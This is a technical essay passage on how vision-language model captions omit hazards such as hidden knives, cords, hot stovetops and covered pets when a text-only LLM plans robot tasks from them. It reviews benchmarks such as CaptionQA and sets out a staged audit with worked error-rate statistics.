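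Often, neither of two captioning models is better for every purpose. For example, a more cautious VLM might mention 90% of knives but also report a knife in 10% of scenes without one, so it misses fewer knives but raises more false alarms. Blackwell (1953), in *Equivalent Comparisons of Experiments*, shows that with only two states, such as knife and no knife, these two error rates are enough to compare the models, and here each model is better on one of them. With knives in 5% of scenes, the cautious VLM gives a lower expected loss when the harm is between about 6 and 171 times as bad as a lost attempt. Below that range, its extra false alarms outweigh the harm it prevents, and above it, the robot should leave the cloth whichever model wrote the caption.

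Total information can still be a helpful signal when the question is known. Zhang and colleagues measured how much the image reduced a VLM's uncertainty about each word of its own description, then grouped the descriptions by their average score. On MathVista, a set of visual mathematics problems, accuracy rose from about 32% in the lowest group to 80% in the highest. But the model saw the question before writing the description, so the information it took from the image was more likely to be relevant. A VLM that describes a counter before any task exists has no question to guide it. Even with a question, training on the information score alone worked much worse than combining it with a reward for correct answers.

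### Repeated captions of one photograph

One response to a 60% mention rate is to caption the same photograph five times. If each caption missed the knife independently, all five would omit it only about 1% of the time (0.4⁵). But if the VLM fails to recognize the same 20% of knives every time, and each caption independently names a recognized knife 75% of the time, all five would omit it about 20% of the time (0.20 + 0.80 × 0.25⁵).

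After five captions that don't mention a knife, the chance that one is present would be about 0.05% if each caption missed it independently. With shared recognition failures, the chance is still about 1%, and no number of extra captions could lower it much. An engineer who assumed independence would underestimate this chance by a factor of about 20.

The shared-failure case is extreme, but there is evidence that real errors repeat. Shi and colleagues had models click on a described item in a screenshot. When GPT-6.1 missed the target, a second attempt found it only 18% of the time, and a third found 7.5% of those that remained. GPT-6.1 hit about 86% of targets in a larger set of such tests, so a second attempt would have succeeded far more often if misses were independent. Finding a described button differs from noticing an unmentioned knife, so these figures can't replace a test on captions,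 but they make it hard to assume that repeated attempts are independent.

Agreement among captions is also a poor sign that they are complete. Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, studied errors that text-only models repeated across 15 random samples. Larger models made fewer errors that varied between samples, but about as many repeated errors. For Llama 3.1 8B on science questions, a detector based on disagreement among samples scored 0.88 on the varying errors and 0.46 on the repeated ones, where 0.5 is no better than guessing.

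It is less clear how far a different model shares the same blind spots. Tan and colleagues found that Llama 3.1 70B repeated the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B had repeated one. In the screenshot tests, Gemini 3.8 found 37% of the targets that GPT-6.1 had missed, about twice as many as GPT-6.1 found on its own second attempt. But *Hidden Clones* (Bugaud, 2026) reports that 17 VLMs from eight families, when answering questions about images, had only as much error diversity as 2.5 to 3.6 independent voters. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that more accurate models tend to agree more when they are wrong.

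The 9.6% figure is probably too optimistic for captions. It counts only cases where two models give the same wrong answer, but two captions can both omit a knife even if they differ in every other way. A second model is likely to catch some knives that a second caption from the same model would miss, but multiplying the two models' miss rates would overstate the benefit.

### When a model uses the image badly

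The data processing inequality limits the information available to a proposer, and Blackwell's comparison assumes that the proposer uses that information as well as possible, but real models don't. If the VLM in the example proposed tasks directly from the photograph, it would still fail to recognize 20% of the knives. At best, scenes with a knife it failed to take into account would fall from 2% to 1% of all scenes. It could also recognize a knife and propose lifting the cloth anyway.

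A model can receive an image and barely use it. *The Visual Insensitivity Gap* (2026) presents six cases in which three VLMs did this and confidently gave the same wrong answer. These cases were selected because all three models failed, so they show that the problem exists but not how common it is.

*A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) explains how processing can help a limited model without violating the data processing inequality. An encrypted message contains all the information in the original, but a reader who can't decrypt it learns almost nothing from it. The paper therefore measures information by how much it improves the predictions of a particular class of models. By that measure, decryption increases the usable information. *Data Checklist* (2024) similarly notes that processing can make existing information easier to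 use without creating any.

A text-only LLM can't read a photograph, but it can use a caption such as "A knife handle sticks out from under the cloth." Captions may also help a VLM that reads images poorly, which *Caption This, Reason That* (2025) tests by replacing the images in a VLM's prompt with captions. But a caption helps only with what it mentions. In the 200 scenes where the caption leaves out the knife, even a stronger LLM can at most infer from the word "kitchen" that there might be one.

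## Which details drop out of captions, and why

In the earlier knife example, the VLM failed to recognize 20% of the visible knives and recognized another 20% without naming them in the caption. These losses have different causes. A VLM may fail to recognize a knife handle because the handle takes up too little of the image. It may also recognize the handle but leave it out of the caption because the captions it learned from rarely mention handles, because its list is limited to five objects, or because it was prompted to skip anything doubtful.

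### Small objects and visual tokens

A VLM divides an image into square patches, often about 30 pixels wide, and turns each patch into a visual token, a series of numbers that the model processes much as it processes a word. Models accept a limited number of tokens per image, so the software shrinks large photographs before dividing them. If an object is then smaller than a patch, the same token represents both the object and part of its surroundings, such as a kitchen counter.

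Shi, Gan and Jiang (2026), in *Why VLMs Miss Small Objects, and When Zooming In Is Safe*, measure an object's size by the number of tokens it spans per side:

S = *ms*/*t*

Here *m* is the object's size in the original image (the square root of its width times its height, in pixels), *s* is the factor by which the image is resized before the model receives it, and *t* is the width of a token. One of their architectural drawings is 11,236 pixels wide. When a model that accepts 2,500 tokens receives the whole drawing, a 74-pixel symbol shrinks to about 13 pixels, or 0.4 of a token.

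Robot photographs are usually much smaller, but the details that matter in them are smaller too. Suppose a photograph is 1,280 by 960 pixels and the visible part of the knife handle is 40 by 10. The handle's size is then 20 pixels, and with tokens 32 pixels wide, S is about 0.6, even though the image needs no shrinking. On simple test images, models needed an S of anywhere from below 0.3 to 1.28 to find half the targets. If handles were as easy to find as those targets, some models would find most handles of this size and others would miss more than half.

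Newer models need fewer tokens per object. With the same number of tokens per image, Gemini 3.8 needed an S of 0.76 to reach 90% recall and precision on the test images, while Gemini 4 needed only 0.29. By that standard, the handle is too small for Gemini 3.8 but large enough for Gemini 4.

Clutter can also cause misses even when every object is large enough. With S held fixed, Qwen3-VL found both targets in images with two, but only 22% of them in images with 96. GPT-6.1 showed no such drop, even at 324 targets. But dense drawings were still hard for the newest models. Given a whole composite floor plan, GPT-6.1 found 63% of the targets, Claude Opus 5.5 found 51% and Gemini 4 found 50%.

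These figures can't be used to estimate how often captions mention knives. The models were given a picture of the target and asked to find every instance, which is more help than a captioning VLM gets, but a kitchen knife is probably more familiar to them than a symbol from an architect's legend. The limit on tokens applies to both robot designs, because a proposer that sees the image turns it into the same kind of tokens.

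Higher resolution doesn't always help, either. *Understanding the Effects of Distractors on Reasoning Vision-Language Models* (2025) reports that accuracy was lowest at 128 to 256 visual tokens, peaked at around 512 to 1,024 and fell slightly at 2,048. Shi and colleagues found a much larger drop when they sent full drawings through GPT-5.6's high-resolution mode. The F1 score, which combines recall and precision, fell from 0.89 to 0.33.

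### What people mention in pictures

VLMs learn to write captions from text about images, written by people or generated by other models. Spain and Perona, in *Some Objects Are More Equal Than Others*, observe that everyday images contain dozens of objects and that people describing them give some much higher priority than others. Berg (2012), in *Understanding and Predicting Importance in Images*, relates this priority to an object's size, location and category, and to how likely it is to appear in that type of scene.

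Larger objects aren't always mentioned more often. In *Measuring and Predicting Tag Importance for Image Retrieval* (2016), people described a dog more often than the larger sofa in the same picture. They also tended to name a whole scene instead of the objects in it, so a caption may mention "a kitchen counter" but not most of the things on it. Even objects in use can go unmentioned. *Subjects and Their Objects* (2016) looked at COCO, a standard collection of captioned photographs, and found that human descriptions included 80% of the objects that a person in the picture was interacting with. A knife that nobody is holding is probably less likely to be mentioned.

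People also leave out certain kinds of information about the objects they name. Kamath, Hessel and colleagues (2026), in *Scale Can't Overcome Pragmatics*, call this reporting bias and explain it by the ordinary rules of conversation. Speakers try to be brief and relevant, so they write "a cat and a dog" without adding that there are no parrots, or which animal is on the left unless they have a reason to. To measure the effect, the team searched training data for words about position, number, absence and time, then checked samples by hand to estimate how often the words described something visible in the image.

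| Training data | Position | Number | Absence | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAION-2B (captions from the web) | 0.1% | 1.7% | 0.1% | 0.2% |
| COCO | 3.7% | 10.4% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| LLaVA-1.5 | 4.7% | 6.0% | 1.4% | 0.6% |
| Molmo | 2.2% | 16.8% | 3.2% | 0.3% |

The word "black" alone appears in 3.2% of LAION captions, but statements about position, time and absence are rarer. Robots need many of these details, such as that an object is "under the cloth" or that "the kettle has just boiled." Because captions rarely mention what is absent, a VLM has few training examples like "there is nothing sharp on the counter," so the LLM usually can't tell whether the VLM checked the counter for knives.

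In Kamath and colleagues' tests, more data and larger models did not remove the problem, and open-source models scored 54 points below people on average. Better instructions to the caption writers helped. For the same COCO photographs, the instructions behind the LLaVA and PixMo datasets produced two to three times as many mentions of number and position as COCO's own instructions. COCO's caption writers could evidently see these details but had no reason to report them. The training sets in the table belong to fairly old models, and developers of newer models may have collected fuller captions.

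### Fixed-length lists and longer captions

When a system prompts a VLM to list five objects, as AutoRT did, the VLM has to rank what it recognizes. If the VLM has learned people's priorities, it will tend to drop small, ordinary things first, such as a knife handle in a kitchen.

Captions written as sentences have no set number of slots for objects, but they may still name only a few. In *Say Less, Hallucinate Less?*, 57% to 65% of the object mentions in captions of COCO photographs repeated a kind of object the caption had already named.

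Asking for a longer caption may recover some missing details, since *Brevity is the Soul of Inference Efficiency* (2026) notes that wordier models naturally cover more of a list of targets. However, *Mitigating Object Hallucinations via Sentence-Level Early Intervention* (2025) found that models name fewer real objects and more invented ones as a caption goes on. Extra length helps to the extent that the VLM uses it to name objects it has not yet mentioned.

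### Generic nouns

A caption can also describe an object with a word too general to be useful. *A Glance Is All You Need* (2026) gives the example "a cat sitting on a table near a lamp," which is correct but omits the cat's markings, the ceramic lamp base, a spiral-bound notebook and the arrangement of the objects. Someone choosing a picture for a website might not need these details, but a robot about to move the lamp should account for the fact that its base can shatter.

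Position can disappear in the same way. In *Proprioception Enhances Vision Language Model in Generating Captions and Subtask Segmentations*, Suzuki, Shimizu and Ogata (2025) had GPT-4V describe videos of a simulated robot arm. Given only the images, it wrote in one case that the arm should put a cereal box in "the designated compartment," although the compartment was visible in the video. When the prompt also contained the arm's joint angles and gripper position, it wrote "the bottom right compartment."

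The chicken thighs example mentioned earlier, from *RAVEN*, shows how a generic noun can make a robot's search fail. The paper compares two kinds of robot memory. ReMEmbR, an earlier system, captions what the camera records and later searches the captions. RAVEN stores numerical representations of the images themselves. One recorded view showed the refrigerated section of a grocery store, and the caption described shelves "filled with packaged food items" and listed their prices to the cent. It did not mention chicken thighs, so a search for them failed. The caption was long enough to include them, but the VLM generated it with no indication that someone would later ask about the meat.

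In another case, ReMEmbR had to find a smart-home controller box, but no caption described it as one. The system searched three times with different wording and settled on a "black device that could be a computer," which was in a different place. On 21 questions about real robot recordings, with GPT-5.2 answering, RAVEN answered 93.3% correctly and ReMEmbR 74.8%. On 157 questions about simulated homes, the scores were 75.6% and 57.3%. Both systems used the same model to represent content for searching. The captions came from GPT-4o-mini, a small model chosen partly for its cost, and a better captioner might narrow the gap. RAVEN's answering model could also look at the retrieved images, so its advantage did not come from the search alone.

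More detail would not have fixed every failure. One long caption of a house's exterior mentioned a chimney, "suggesting the presence of a fireplace inside." A search for a fireplace then returned the view of the roof.

In *Vision-Free Retrieval*, Ntinou, Xenos and colleagues (2025) give a rough measure of how many objects a detailed description names. They replaced photographs with text so that a search engine could work without images. A VLM wrote a detailed description of each photograph, then a structured list of objects and their attributes. When the team compared the result with the objects people had labeled in COCO, which has 80 classes, 69% matched by exact name.

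Not all of the other 31% were omissions. A description that says "sofa" where COCO says "couch" counts as a miss, and Ntinou and colleagues point out that the true overlap may be higher because they did not count synonyms or paraphrases. "Sofa" gives a robot the same information as "couch", but "utensils" in place of "knife", which also counts as a miss, removes the word that a safety rule would need. The 31% combines both kinds of miss with objects that the text leaves out entirely. COCO also has no class for cables and does not label temperature, so even a perfect score would not show whether descriptions mention cables or hot objects, two common household hazards.

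### Instructions to leave out uncertain items

Engineers have a good reason to tell a VLM to mention only what it is sure of, because prompting can reduce hallucination. *Metric-Driven Reinforcement Learning for Object Hallucination Reduction in LVLM-Based Image Captioning* (2026) tested a prompt against hallucination on InstructBLIP, an older VLM. With the prompt, the share of mentioned objects that were not in the image fell from 25.8% to 20.9%, and the share of captions with at least one such object fell from 59.1% to 45.1%.

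But a model can also lower its hallucination scores by naming fewer objects, as the RLAIF-V model did. *Say Less, Hallucinate Less?* examined that model and three other versions of LLaVA-1.5-7B, all retrained to hallucinate less. The original model named 80.5% of the labeled objects in 500 COCO photographs, while the retrained versions named 65.1% to 76.2%. For three of the four, making the original model stop writing sooner reproduced 58% to 86% of the reduction in hallucination.

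When made to write more, the same three versions recovered only 2% to 9% of the lost coverage, because nearly all the added mentions repeated objects already in the caption. Yet the original model's caption of the same photograph named about half of the kinds of object the three versions missed. This suggests that the training changed what the models reported more than what they could recognize.

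Other methods show a similar pattern. The method in *Targeting the Attention Heads Behind Object Hallucination in LLaVA* (2026) cut the average caption from 61.1 words to 29.6, and the share of real objects named fell from 78% to 70%. *Same Attention, Different Truths* (2026) describes a method that avoided this trade-off, reducing hallucination while keeping coverage slightly above the original model's, but most of the methods it was compared with lowered coverage.

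A prompt that tells a VLM to leave out uncertain items also sets the wrong threshold for safety. In the earlier example, where the harm was 100 times as bad as a lost attempt, even a 1% chance of a knife was enough reason to leave the cloth alone. Yet the prompt would allow the VLM to omit a dark shape with an estimated 70% chance of being a knife handle.

### Four household hazards

The studies above count labeled objects and symbols in drawings, so they do not show how often captions omit a particular hazard, but they suggest how captions could omit each of the following.

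Suppose a paring knife lies uncovered among some spoons beside the sink. The photograph shows its blade, but the caption reads "a sink with some utensils next to it." The LLM proposes putting the utensils in a drawer, and the gripper closes on the blade or swings it toward someone nearby. Robots do get instructions this general. Ahn and colleagues used "pick utensil" as one of the tasks to test a control model trained on AutoRT's data. An LLM might infer that the utensils could include a knife, but it can't confirm this from the caption. The image would normally be enough to identify the knife, provided the knife spans enough tokens.

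An electric kettle stands at the back of the counter, and its cord runs under a chopping board. People who mention a kettle seldom mention its cord, so a natural caption is "a kettle and a wooden chopping board". If the LLM then proposes moving the board to the sink, the arm could pull the kettle over. The cord is visible on both sides of the board, so a proposer with the image has enough information to leave the board alone. The cord may still be hard to detect. A cord 3 pixels wide and 300 long has an S of about 0.9, larger than the knife handle's, but it fills less than a tenth of each 32-pixel token it crosses. Shi and colleagues' thresholds may not hold for such thin shapes. The photograph also can't show whether the cord is live if the socket is out of view.

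A caption can omit that a surface is hot. If someone has just switched off an electric stove and left, the glass may look the same as when it was cold, and the caption may call it "a clean black stovetop." The LLM might then propose putting the sponge or a plastic bowl on it to clear counter space. The image often doesn't show the heat either. Unless there is a visible sign such as a flame, a glowing ring or a warning light, a proposer that sees the image could suggest the same task. Without such a sign, the robot would need a thermal camera, a signal from the stove or an earlier image of the stove in use.

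**A sleeping pet.** Of the four, a cat in plain view is probably the least likely to be left out of a caption, because people like to mention animals. The risk is greater when the cat is partly hidden, such as a dark cat under a dark blanket with only its tail showing. The caption may be "a couch with pillows and a rumpled blanket," and the LLM may propose folding the blanket. A caption that mentions the cat can lead to the same proposal if it omits the cat's position. Given "a couch with a blanket and a cat," the LLM has no reason to think that the cat is under the blanket. A model that sees the photograph can avoid this mistake if it recognizes the tail and infers where the rest of the cat is. If the blanket covers the cat completely, the model can't tell it from a cushion in one still image, although a few seconds of video might show it breathing.

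### A cable that the VLM named

In AutoRT, by contrast, the VLM did report a cable, and the proposer suggested handling it anyway. Ahn and colleagues were testing whether a human request could steer the proposals, and for a cluttered desk the request was "how would you clean this mess?" They also ran a baseline that paired random verbs with objects the VLM had detected. For this scene, the baseline produced "close cable," so the VLM's output must have included "cable."

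With the request in its prompt, the LLM proposed to "carefully unplug the cable from the electronics on the desk and coil it neatly" and to gather up a wire and wrap it. Without the request, it suggested tidying the cord and cable or moving the cord across the table, but the published examples do not include unplugging anything. These proposals had not yet gone through the task filter, which might have rejected some.

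Unplugging the cable violates rule S3, which gives a computer and a tablet as examples of electrical objects. A plausible explanation is that a request to clean up made the cable look like clutter, and that a loose cable did not resemble the rule's examples closely enough. The request strongly influenced the proposals. Across 75 tasks in five scenes, it raised the share that were relevant from 28% to 61%, while the share the robot could feasibly do fell from 83% to 77%. The evaluation did not score safety separately.

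The LLM had enough information to apply the rule, since its own proposal mentions electronics and implies that the cable is plugged in. Unplugging a cable may be harmless, as it would be with a phone charger, but a more complete caption would have added little, because the hazard was already in the LLM's input and the LLM did not treat it as one.

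## Measuring how much a caption loses

The 60% mention rate in the knife example was an assumption, and so was the even split of the omissions between recognition and writing. A team with a real robot has to measure both.

One way to measure the loss is to ask questions about a scene and count how many a reader can answer from the caption alone. *VQA* (2015), an early collection of questions about images, tested people this way. Those who had only a human-written caption answered significantly fewer questions correctly than those who saw the image. Newer benchmarks use a language model as the reader, which lets them ask dozens of questions about each image.

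### How CaptionQA works

*CaptionQA* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) is the most useful of these benchmarks for robotics. It has 33,027 multiple-choice questions about 657 images in four domains: everyday photographs, documents, shopping pages and embodied AI. The embodied AI part has 9,274 questions about 200 images from robot recordings, indoor scans and first-person video.

The VLM under test first captions each image without seeing the questions. A text-only model, Qwen2.5-72B, then answers the questions from the caption. The VLM also answers the same questions directly from the image, and the gap is the difference between the two accuracies.

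On every question except the yes/no ones, the reader can choose "Cannot answer from the caption." A correct answer scores 1, a wrong answer scores 0, and "cannot answer" scores 1/K + 0.05, where K is the number of other options. With four other options that is 0.30, slightly more than the 0.25 expected from random guessing. Yang and colleagues chose this rule because they prefer a caption that leaves something out to one that misleads.

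That preference makes less sense for a robot, because the LLM may propose lifting the cloth whether the caption omits the knife or calls it a spoon. A caption that didn't contain the answer to any four-option question would still score 30%. Anyone using CaptionQA to choose a captioning model for a robot should therefore look at plain accuracy and the share of "cannot answer" responses, which the supplement lists separately.

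The way the team made the questions also affects the results. Three OpenAI models wrote them from a list of topics. Qwen2.5-72B then tried each question ten times without the image, and the team discarded those it answered correctly more often than chance would explain. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro answered the remaining questions from the images. If both models chose the expected answer, the question went straight into the benchmark, and people reviewed the rest. Most of the final questions are therefore ones that both models had already answered correctly, which favors them when they answer from the image.

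### The gap on embodied images

The table shows results for four models on the embodied images, with captions written in response to the prompt "Describe this image in detail." The image accuracies are the caption accuracies plus the published gaps. (The gaps must refer to plain accuracy, since adding GPT-5's gap to its partial-credit score would give more than 100%.)

| Model | Accuracy from the image | Accuracy from the caption | Gap in points | "Cannot answer" |
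|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 98.0% | 84.2% | 13.8 | 9.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 98.0% | 82.2% | 15.8 | 11.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 86.1% | 57.1% | 29.1 | 35.8% |
| LLaVA-OneVision-7B | 90.2% | 48.4% | 41.8 | 44.4% |

The paper's introduction states that the gap in the embodied domain "exceeds 40%." That is true only of LLaVA-OneVision-7B, a small open model. The gaps for the two strongest models are about a third of that size, though losing one answer in seven is still a large loss.

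The models differ mainly in how much their captions leave out. The reader chose "cannot answer" about five times as often with LLaVA-OneVision's captions as with GPT-5's, while wrong answers made up roughly a tenth of the total or less for all four models. A model's accuracy with the image also did not reliably predict the quality of its captions. LLaVA-OneVision answered more questions correctly than Claude Sonnet 4.5 when both had the image, but the reader answered fewer correctly from LLaVA-OneVision's captions.

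Each VLM answered the image questions itself, but Qwen2.5-72B answered all the caption questions, so part of each gap may come from Qwen misreading a caption that contained the answer. The 9,274 questions also give less precision than the same number of independent questions would, because about 46 questions depend on each caption and one poor caption can cause dozens of errors.

### Longer captions and lists of categories

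Yang and colleagues compared four caption prompts. Captions averaged 21 words when the prompt asked for a very short caption and 317 when it asked for a detailed description. The longer captions raised accuracy by an average of 33.8 points across the benchmark's 25 question categories. Asking for a "very long and detailed" caption increased the average length to 471 words but added only 0.35 points.

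The fourth prompt listed the categories the questions would cover and asked the VLM to describe the image from each perspective, skipping any that didn't apply. It produced the longest captions, at about 650 words, yet accuracy fell in 23 of the 25 categories compared with the "very long" prompt, by 10.8 points on average. Yang and colleagues found that models often copied the list's format, writing a short entry under each heading instead of describing what was there. This is a reason to test a hazard checklist before adding it to a caption prompt.

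The averages hide some variation, though. These are the accuracies on the embodied images alone:

| Model | Very short | Detailed | Very long | List of categories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 41.4% | 84.2% | 80.4% | 81.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 40.8% | 82.2% | 84.1% | 81.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 35.0% | 57.1% | 61.1% | 62.2% |
| LLaVA-OneVision-7B | 29.6% | 48.4% | 55.2% | 49.3% |

Claude Sonnet 4.5 did best with the list, five points above its result with the ordinary detailed prompt. The "very long" prompt raised LLaVA-OneVision's result by almost seven points and lowered GPT-5's by almost four. Very short captions were clearly worse for every model, but which of the longer prompts worked best depended on the VLM.

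GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro answered 98% of the same questions when they had the image, so they could recognize most of the missing details when a question pointed to them. Yang and colleagues attribute the remaining losses on embodied images to an "information bottleneck" and conclude that models need richer visual understanding, but limited visual understanding can't fully explain the losses for these two models.

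### What CaptionQA's questions cover

None of these figures measures how often captions mention hazards. The supplement sorts the embodied questions into six broad categories: perception, spatial context, activities and tasks, motion, sensors, and the uses of objects. None concerns danger, and the detailed list under perception includes color, shape, size, material and state but not temperature. Safety appears only in the list for shopping pages, with examples such as "child-safe material."

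Some of the questions still test details that a robot would need. One of the hardest embodied examples is a question about where some black boxes on a shelf are in relation to the papers there. The boxes are under the papers, but only 10% of the models' captions led the reader to that answer. All of the captions led to the right answer when the question was whether the scene was indoors. A knife under a cloth is the same kind of spatial relation, so a high average score on embodied images would be weak evidence that a caption mentions where the knife is.

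### Results for 2026 models

The CaptionQA leaderboard opened in November 2025 with 24 models, led by GPT-5. *Momentum-Coupled Rubric Adaptation for Detailed Image Captioning* (2026) has since used the benchmark to evaluate captioning methods, again with a fixed text-only reader. The clearest figures for newer commercial models come from a similar test in *CapProbe* (Huang, Yan and colleagues, 2026), with 25,650 questions about 346 images of many kinds.

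The reader attempted 73.7% of the questions with captions from Gemini 3.1 Pro, 58.3% with captions from Claude Opus 4.8, and 50.5% with captions from GPT-5.5. About 93% to 94% of the attempted answers were correct in each case, so omission was again the main problem. Given the same prompt, GPT-5.5 wrote much shorter captions than Gemini 3.1 Pro (222 tokens on average against 561). Even with captions from the small open model Qwen3-VL-8B, the reader attempted more questions (59.4%) than with those from GPT-5.5, so a more capable model doesn't necessarily write more complete captions by default.

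Gemini 3.1 Pro's lead may be partly an artifact, because it also wrote the descriptions of image regions from which the team generated the questions. The choice of reader affected the scores even more. From the same Gemini 3.1 Pro captions, Qwen3-32B answered 68.7% of all questions correctly, Qwen3-8B answered 43.3% and Llama-3.1-8B answered 78.2%. Huang and colleagues think this is mainly because some readers guess more readily than others. The three captioning models they tested this way stayed in the same order with every reader, so the test can rank captioning models. But a score such as 68.7% depends on the reader as well as the captions, and the reader that matters for a robot is its own task proposer.

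### An audit for a robot team

No public benchmark reports how often captions mention hazards in front of a particular robot, so the team has to stage scenes and photograph them with the robot's own camera. Each scene contains one known hazard, such as a knife under a cloth, a cord under a chopping board, a stove with its warning light on or a realistic toy cat under a blanket. Someone who didn't set up the scene should check that the hazard is visible at the resolution the VLM receives. If it isn't, the scene belongs in a separate test of the camera.

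The team also photographs each scene with the hazard removed. Without these control images, a VLM that reported a knife in every kitchen would appear perfect. The person who staged the scene writes a reference description of every object and what is on, under or beside it.

Writing the questions needn't be expensive. Yang and colleagues estimate that adding a domain of about 150 images to CaptionQA costs $40 to $60 in model fees and takes about one day of an expert's time, although staging hazards would take longer than collecting existing photographs. Having models check the questions, as CaptionQA did, and discarding any they got wrong would spoil the audit by removing the hazards that models find hardest to detect.

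For each photograph, the team collects three kinds of evidence. The first is the VLM's answer to a direct question, such as "Is there anything sharp on this counter, and if so, where?" A question about "the knife under the cloth" would give away the answer. The question should go in a separate session from the caption request so that neither affects the other. Even a neutral question cues the VLM to look for sharp objects, so a correct answer shows that it can recognize the knife when prompted, but not that it noticed the knife while captioning.

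The next step is to check the caption, and *CAPEval* (2026) offers a simple way to do it. A language model compares the caption with a human-made checklist and marks each item as correct, wrong or not mentioned, using only the text. For a robot, each checklist item should include anything that makes the object dangerous. "Knife partly under the gray cloth" is a better item than "knife", and a caption that mentions only "utensils" doesn't satisfy either. The checker should receive exactly the text that the proposer receives, after any step that shortens it to a few object names. A person should recheck a sample of the verdicts.

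Finally, the team generates proposals from the caption, the photograph and the reference description, perhaps ten tasks from each. A hazard counts as avoided if none of the ten tasks would touch or disturb it. A single harmless proposal would be weaker evidence, since the model might have proposed moving the sponge regardless of the knife. The team also runs the model with an empty caption to measure how often it avoids the hazards by chance.

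The same model should write all these proposals, with the same instructions. If the robot's LLM can't take images, the team can run it on the caption and the reference description, then run a multimodal model separately on the caption, the description and the image. Comparing one model's proposals from captions with another model's proposals from images would repeat CaptionQA's problem of changing the model along with the input.

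Kim, Min and Jung (2026), in *Read Before You Use*, made a comparison of this kind with questions about an AI agent's past experiences. The same small model, Qwen3-VL-4B, answered from different versions of the stored images:

| What replaced or accompanied the images | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Nothing (images only) | 53.9% |
| Reference captions | 75.6% |
| Captions by Qwen3-VL-4B | 48.6% |
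| Captions by GPT-4o-mini | 46.9% |
| Images plus captions by Qwen3-VL-4B | 52.1% |

The reference captions show that the model read the images poorly, and that good text would have helped it far more than the images did. Without them, the difference of five to seven points between images and generated captions might have suggested that the generated captions lost little. The reference captions had an advantage, because the team kept only questions that they could answer. Even so, the model got about a quarter of these questions wrong with all the necessary information in words. A robotics team that includes a reference description in its tests can detect both a proposer that reads images badly and an LLM that mishandles a hazard it has been told about.

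### A worked example with 200 hazards

Suppose the team audits a caption-first pipeline on 200 visible hazards, each in a different scene, and gets these results:

| Stage | Hazards that pass | Lost at this stage | Pass rate at this stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hazard is visible in the photograph | 200 | | |
| VLM recognizes it on direct questioning | 160 | 40 | 80% |
| Caption names it | 120 | 40 | 75% |
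| Proposer respects it | 114 | 6 | 95% |

The pipeline handles 114 of the 200 hazards properly. Of the 86 failures, 40 are in recognition, 40 in writing and 6 in proposing. The mention rate is 120/200, or 60%.

The counts give a rough estimate of how much each repair could help. If the caption named every hazard that the VLM recognized, 160 would reach the proposer, and at its current 95% rate it would respect 152 of them, 38 more than it does now. If the VLM recognized every hazard but still named only three-quarters of them, the gain would be about 28. A flawless proposer working from the current captions would gain only 6. These estimates are optimistic, because the hazards that the system now misses are probably harder than the ones it handles. If the proposer respects only 170 of the 200 hazards when given reference descriptions that include them all, better captions would help less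 than the 95% rate suggests.

The writing failures correspond to "know but cannot tell," a measure introduced in *What Is a Good Caption?* (Liu, Xie and colleagues, 2025). It is the share of facts that a model gets right when asked directly but omits or misstates in its caption. In the example it is 40/160, or 25%. Among seven large models of the time, the average ranged from about 25% for Gemini 1.5 Pro to 43% for Qwen2-VL-72B. The rate depended heavily on the kind of fact. For GPT-4o, it was 13% for the type of object, 35% for spatial relations and 55% for the number of objects. These models are old, but the pattern suggests scoring object types, such as "knife," separately from spatial relations, such as "under the cloth."

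A model may pass a later stage after failing an earlier one. Kim and colleagues tested whether their model could read the relevant facts from the stored evidence and whether it could answer the original question. In 8% to 10% of cases, it answered correctly after failing the reading test. Similarly, a caption may name a knife that the VLM missed when asked about it directly. Suppose this was true of 10 of the 120 named hazards. Then only 110 of the 160 recognized hazards were named, which leaves 50 writing failures, and the other 30 omissions were recognition failures. Subtracting the totals would give only 40 writing failures, so the team should record the result of every test for every hazard.

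### How precise the rates are

With 200 hazards, the standard error of the 60% mention rate is √(0.6 × 0.4/200), or about 3.5 percentage points, which gives a 95% confidence interval of roughly 53% to 67%. This is precise enough to distinguish this VLM from one with a mention rate of 80%, but not reliably from one with a rate of 65%. The proposer's failure rate is less certain relative to its size. Six failures among 120 named hazards is 5%, with an interval from about 2% to 10%.

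If the 200 hazards include 50 each of knives, cables, hot surfaces and pets, a 60% mention rate for one type has a confidence interval of about 46% to 74%. Mention rates are likely to differ by type, and the overall rate can hide this. Captions that named 45 of the pets, 30 of the knives, 30 of the hot surfaces and 15 of the cables would have an overall rate of 60% but miss 70% of the cables.

The intervals also assume that the scenes are independent. A team that tested 200 photographs of the same counter with the same knife would learn little about other kitchens, however narrow the calculated interval. A higher required mention rate also takes more scenes to verify. In the earlier table of costs, lifting the cloth was acceptable at a harm of 1,000 only if the mention rate was at least 98.1%. If captions named all 200 hazards, the team could conclude with 95% confidence only that the rate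 was above about 98.5%. A single omission would lower that figure to about 97.7%, below the required rate.

### Why averages hide these differences

Ordinary caption scores can't reveal these failures. CIDEr, the score that Zeng and colleagues used, doesn't penalize a caption for omitting a knife handle that the human-written captions also omit. CLIPScore needs no human captions. *A Reconstruction-Based Framework for Caption Evaluation Beyond Reference Captions* (2026) explains that CLIPScore converts the image and the caption into numerical representations and measures how similar they are. But it produces a single number for the whole caption, and Huang and colleagues point out that such a number can't identify which details are right or wrong. Counting the objects a caption names isn't enough either, because it treats a missing spoon and a missing knife alike.

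The average safety of proposed tasks has a different weakness. It can stay high even when a system handles hazards badly, because most scenes contain nothing dangerous. Suppose the 200 hazards were spread across 4,000 ordinary scenes, with one proposed task per scene. If all 86 failures led to an unsafe task, 97.9% of the tasks would still be safe, and a system that disturbed all 200 hazards would score 95%.

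Testing only scenes with hazards removes that problem, but a proposed task can still avoid a hazard by luck. If half of the tasks proposed for the 80 unnamed hazards happened to involve something else on the counter, the safety rate would be (114 + 40)/200, or 77%, although the pipeline handled only 57% of the hazards properly. The rate could then fall if the team prompted for more varied tasks, even if the captions stayed the same.

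A single success rate also doesn't show which part of the pipeline to repair. Another pipeline might recognize 194 of the 200 hazards, name 190 and respect 114. It would have the same 57% success rate as the first, but 76 of its 86 failures would occur after the caption had named the hazard. Better captions could prevent at most ten of those 86 failures, so the team should work on the proposer or the task filter instead.

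## Comparing caption-based planners with planners that see the image

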